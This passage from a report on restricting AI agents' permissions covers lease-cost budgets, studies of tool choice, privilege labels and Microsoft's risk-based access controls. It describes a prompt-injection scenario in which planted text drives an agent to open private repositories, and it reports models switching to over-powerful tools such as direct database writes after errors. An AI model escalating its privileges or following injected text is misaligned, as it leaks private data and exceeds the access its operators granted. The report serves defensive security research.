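where φ is the share of three dangerous properties present in the session. These are untrusted input, sensitive data, and a channel through which the agent can send data out or change something. With one property present, φ is 1/3 and the multiplier is 1.5. With two, φ is 2/3 and the multiplier is 3. Adding the third would mean dividing by zero, and the ceiling forbids it.

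| Points per minute | No dangerous properties | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | Refused |
| Write | 3 | 4.5 | 9 | Refused |
| Administer | 9 | 13.5 | 27 | Refused |

Suppose a coding assistant has to fix a build in a public repository. It has been reading issues that anyone can post, so it has already taken in untrusted input. Borrowing read access to the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 points a minute. Write access adds an outside channel because the repository is public, so borrowing both uses (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 points a minute.

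If the assistant requested read and write access at the start and kept both for 20 minutes, it would use 240 points. If it requested only read access, added write access after 6 minutes, and gave up both 6 minutes later, it would use 93, including a small surcharge for the second request. The second plan also leaves write access open to misuse for 6 minutes instead of 20. It is unclear whether agents would choose this plan, since a language model has no natural reason to save points.

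In the same example, an attacker's planted text makes the agent request one private repository after another. The surcharge grows with each request until the remaining budget is too small for a ninth. The budget then runs out, which ends all eight leases, but by then the agent has held each repository for 11 to 18 minutes, long enough to read it. The ceiling stops the leak because it blocks the agent from opening a public pull request. It still applies after the leases end because the agent may remember what it read.

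This would block some ordinary work. A developer who wants to copy private code into a public project would need an exception. Long jobs would also use up the budget, which holds 600 points and refills at five a minute. Reading and writing in a public repository uses seven points a minute more than the refill, so a full budget would last less than an hour and a half, even without surcharges for renewing the leases.

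For a company with agents already at work, the hardest requirement is that the new issuer must supply every credential. If somebody pasted a broad token into a settings file two years ago, the agent can use it without spending any points. The company would have to find and replace such tokens first, which is much of the work of narrowing access anyway. Once running, the system could help prevent permission creep by proposing to remove baseline permissions that the agent no longer uses.

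### When a weaker tool would do

Even an agent with narrowed access may have several tools that can finish a job, some with far more power than the job needs. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested which tools agents choose in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offered six tools that could each complete the task, three of which had unnecessary power. To change an employee's manager, for example, an agent could use the normal personnel system or write directly to the company's database. The weaker tools sometimes returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection.

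Qwen3-8B, a small open model, used an over-powerful tool before trying all the weaker ones in 64.9% of scenarios, the highest share among the 11 models. Six of the models did so in more than 30% of scenarios, while GLM-5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in fewer than 10%. AI companies have since released more capable models, which may behave differently.

GPT-5.2 chose most of its over-powerful tools after weaker ones returned errors. It started with an over-powerful tool in only five scenarios, but switched to one after trying one weaker tool in 13 scenarios and after trying two in 35. Late restrictions could prompt the same behavior, because withdrawing a permission also produces errors. An agent that loses access to the personnel system might turn to a database tool that the administrator overlooked. The errors in the test were unrelated to permissions, so an agent might respond better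 to a clear refusal. Still, a company would be wise to withdraw the most powerful tools first.

In October, Parkinson and colleagues tried a simple remedy on eight models, using the same scenarios. They added a label to each tool's description stating its privilege level, such as "administer, cost 9/10". In other runs, they told the model to prefer the least powerful tool, combined that instruction with the privilege label, or added an irrelevant label showing the tool's typical response time.

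Privilege labels alone reduced premature use of over-powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, while the irrelevant labels didn't reduce it in any model. But the privilege labels often only delayed the switch to an over-powerful tool. In one scenario, the large open model Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article. Without labels, it tried one standard tool, got an error and switched to an over-powerful one. With labels, it tried all three standard tools once before switching. With both the labels and the instruction, it retried the first tool, which worked.

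The table compares runs that had neither the labels nor the instruction with runs that had both, for six of the eight models.

| Model | Used an over-powerful tool | Completed the task | Completed it without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2% → 39.3% | 96.0% → 90.4% | 18.8% → 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3% → 57.0% | 92.8% → 87.7% | 5.5% → 30.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 62.9% → 51.3% | 66.7% → 82.0% | 3.9% → 30.7% |
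| GPT-5.2 | 16.0% → 2.4% | 66.9% → 68.2% | 50.9% → 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% → 3.3% | 19.9% → 23.3% | 11.9% → 20.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% → 2.0% | 82.0% → 53.9% | 69.1% → 51.8% |

For Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K2.5, task completion fell by five or six points, but safe completion rose by much more. Llama-3.1-8B looks safer in the first column partly because it failed more often, frequently by calling tools that didn't exist. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed few tasks because it usually tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. This is good for security but frustrating for anyone waiting for the work.

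Labels are easy to add to agents already in use because they take no permission away from anyone. They don't have to be perfect, either. Two small models kept most of the benefit when the researchers replaced 30% of the costs with random numbers. But labels and instructions don't enforce anything, and an attacker's text could tell the agent to ignore them. Agents still used over-powerful tools in every row of the table.

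### Cutting access in the middle of a task

Microsoft's new controls let an agent keep its access until its behaviour looks risky. *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026) presented them on 19 October. The system keeps a risk score for each agent and updates it using the agent's activity and signals elsewhere in the company. As the score rises, the agent can lose write access but keep read access, reach fewer resources, or have to wait for human approval, according to Digital Matters' *Microsoft's Agent Risk Controls Treat AI Agents as Insiders* (2026). At the highest risk levels, the company can isolate or stop the agent.

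A related feature, Dynamic Permissions, grants access for one task and removes it afterwards. *How Microsoft Entra Dynamic Permissions preview works* (Bradley, 2026) described a preview version on 17 November. The preview can also find agents that already have more access than they need (Nair, 2026, *MS Entra Dynamic Permissions For Detecting Excessive AI Agent Access*). It is therefore one of the few designs here that deal directly with access granted years ago.

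Accounts of the launch describe what the controls do but give no results for attacks stopped or work lost. A made-up example shows why it helps to cut access in stages. Suppose an agent performs 10,000 tasks a month, one of them goes wrong, and the risk score flags that task along with 1% of the others. Stopping the agent at every flag would interrupt about 100 good tasks to catch the bad one. Removing only write access would interrupt about 30 good tasks, if 70% of tasks needed only to read. But a hijacked agent could still read private data.

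Removing an agent's access during a task can also cause problems. If it loses write access halfway through moving customer records to a new system, it may leave some records in both places and others out of date. Letting it finish would avoid this but give an attacker more time.

Under Dynamic Permissions, an agent can't receive access that its sponsoring employee lacks, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks* (2026). This limit is loose because employees use little of their own access. In its November announcements, Microsoft (2026) warned that the existing backlog of identity problems will become an agent security problem.

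### From a clean benchmark to a working office

The experiments by Noyan, Yang and Parkinson all started with agents that had no history. Each of Noyan's tasks was independent, so a failure couldn't delay the payroll or another team's report. Yang and colleagues checked that a weaker tool could do each job. In an office, the most powerful tool may be the only one that works with the old invoicing system, so someone would have to build a narrower replacement before withdrawing it.

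Narrowing access may also be easier in offices in one respect, because an agent that has handled the same invoices for a year leaves a record of what it used. Noyan's classifier had to work from the text of each task. A system that used both the record and the text might refuse fewer necessary permissions.

None of these experiments took a group of agents with long-standing, broad access, narrowed it, and measured what happened to the work. Such a test could begin without blocking anything. Noyan's design has an observe-only mode that records what it would have refused, and Parkinson and colleagues suggest replaying records of past tasks to set their prices. Microsoft already offers similar reports for guest accounts, which show whom a policy will affect before it starts.

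Observation can't show how an agent would react to being refused access. It might find another safe route, use a more powerful tool or give up, and its users might give it their own logins. To find out, researchers would have to enforce the restriction on a randomly chosen half of the workflows and leave the other half unchanged. Workflows that share a token should go in the same half, since narrowing the token affects them all.

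The researchers should count failed jobs, hours of repair and permissions that administrators restored. They should also plant harmless test attacks in both halves and record what the agents could reach. Without the test attacks, a restriction that broke nothing would look like a success even if it protected nothing. The test should last at least a year so that it includes annual jobs like the tax filing and the researchers can see how many restrictions are still in force at the end.

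The test would have to be fairly large. Suppose 2% of workflows normally fail in a given month and the restriction raises this to 6%. The researchers would need about 370 workflows in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if many of the workflows shared tokens. Few companies have that many, but a vendor could run the test across willing customers. Microsoft (2026) says that organisations have registered more than 50 million agents since May in Agent 365, its system for managing them.
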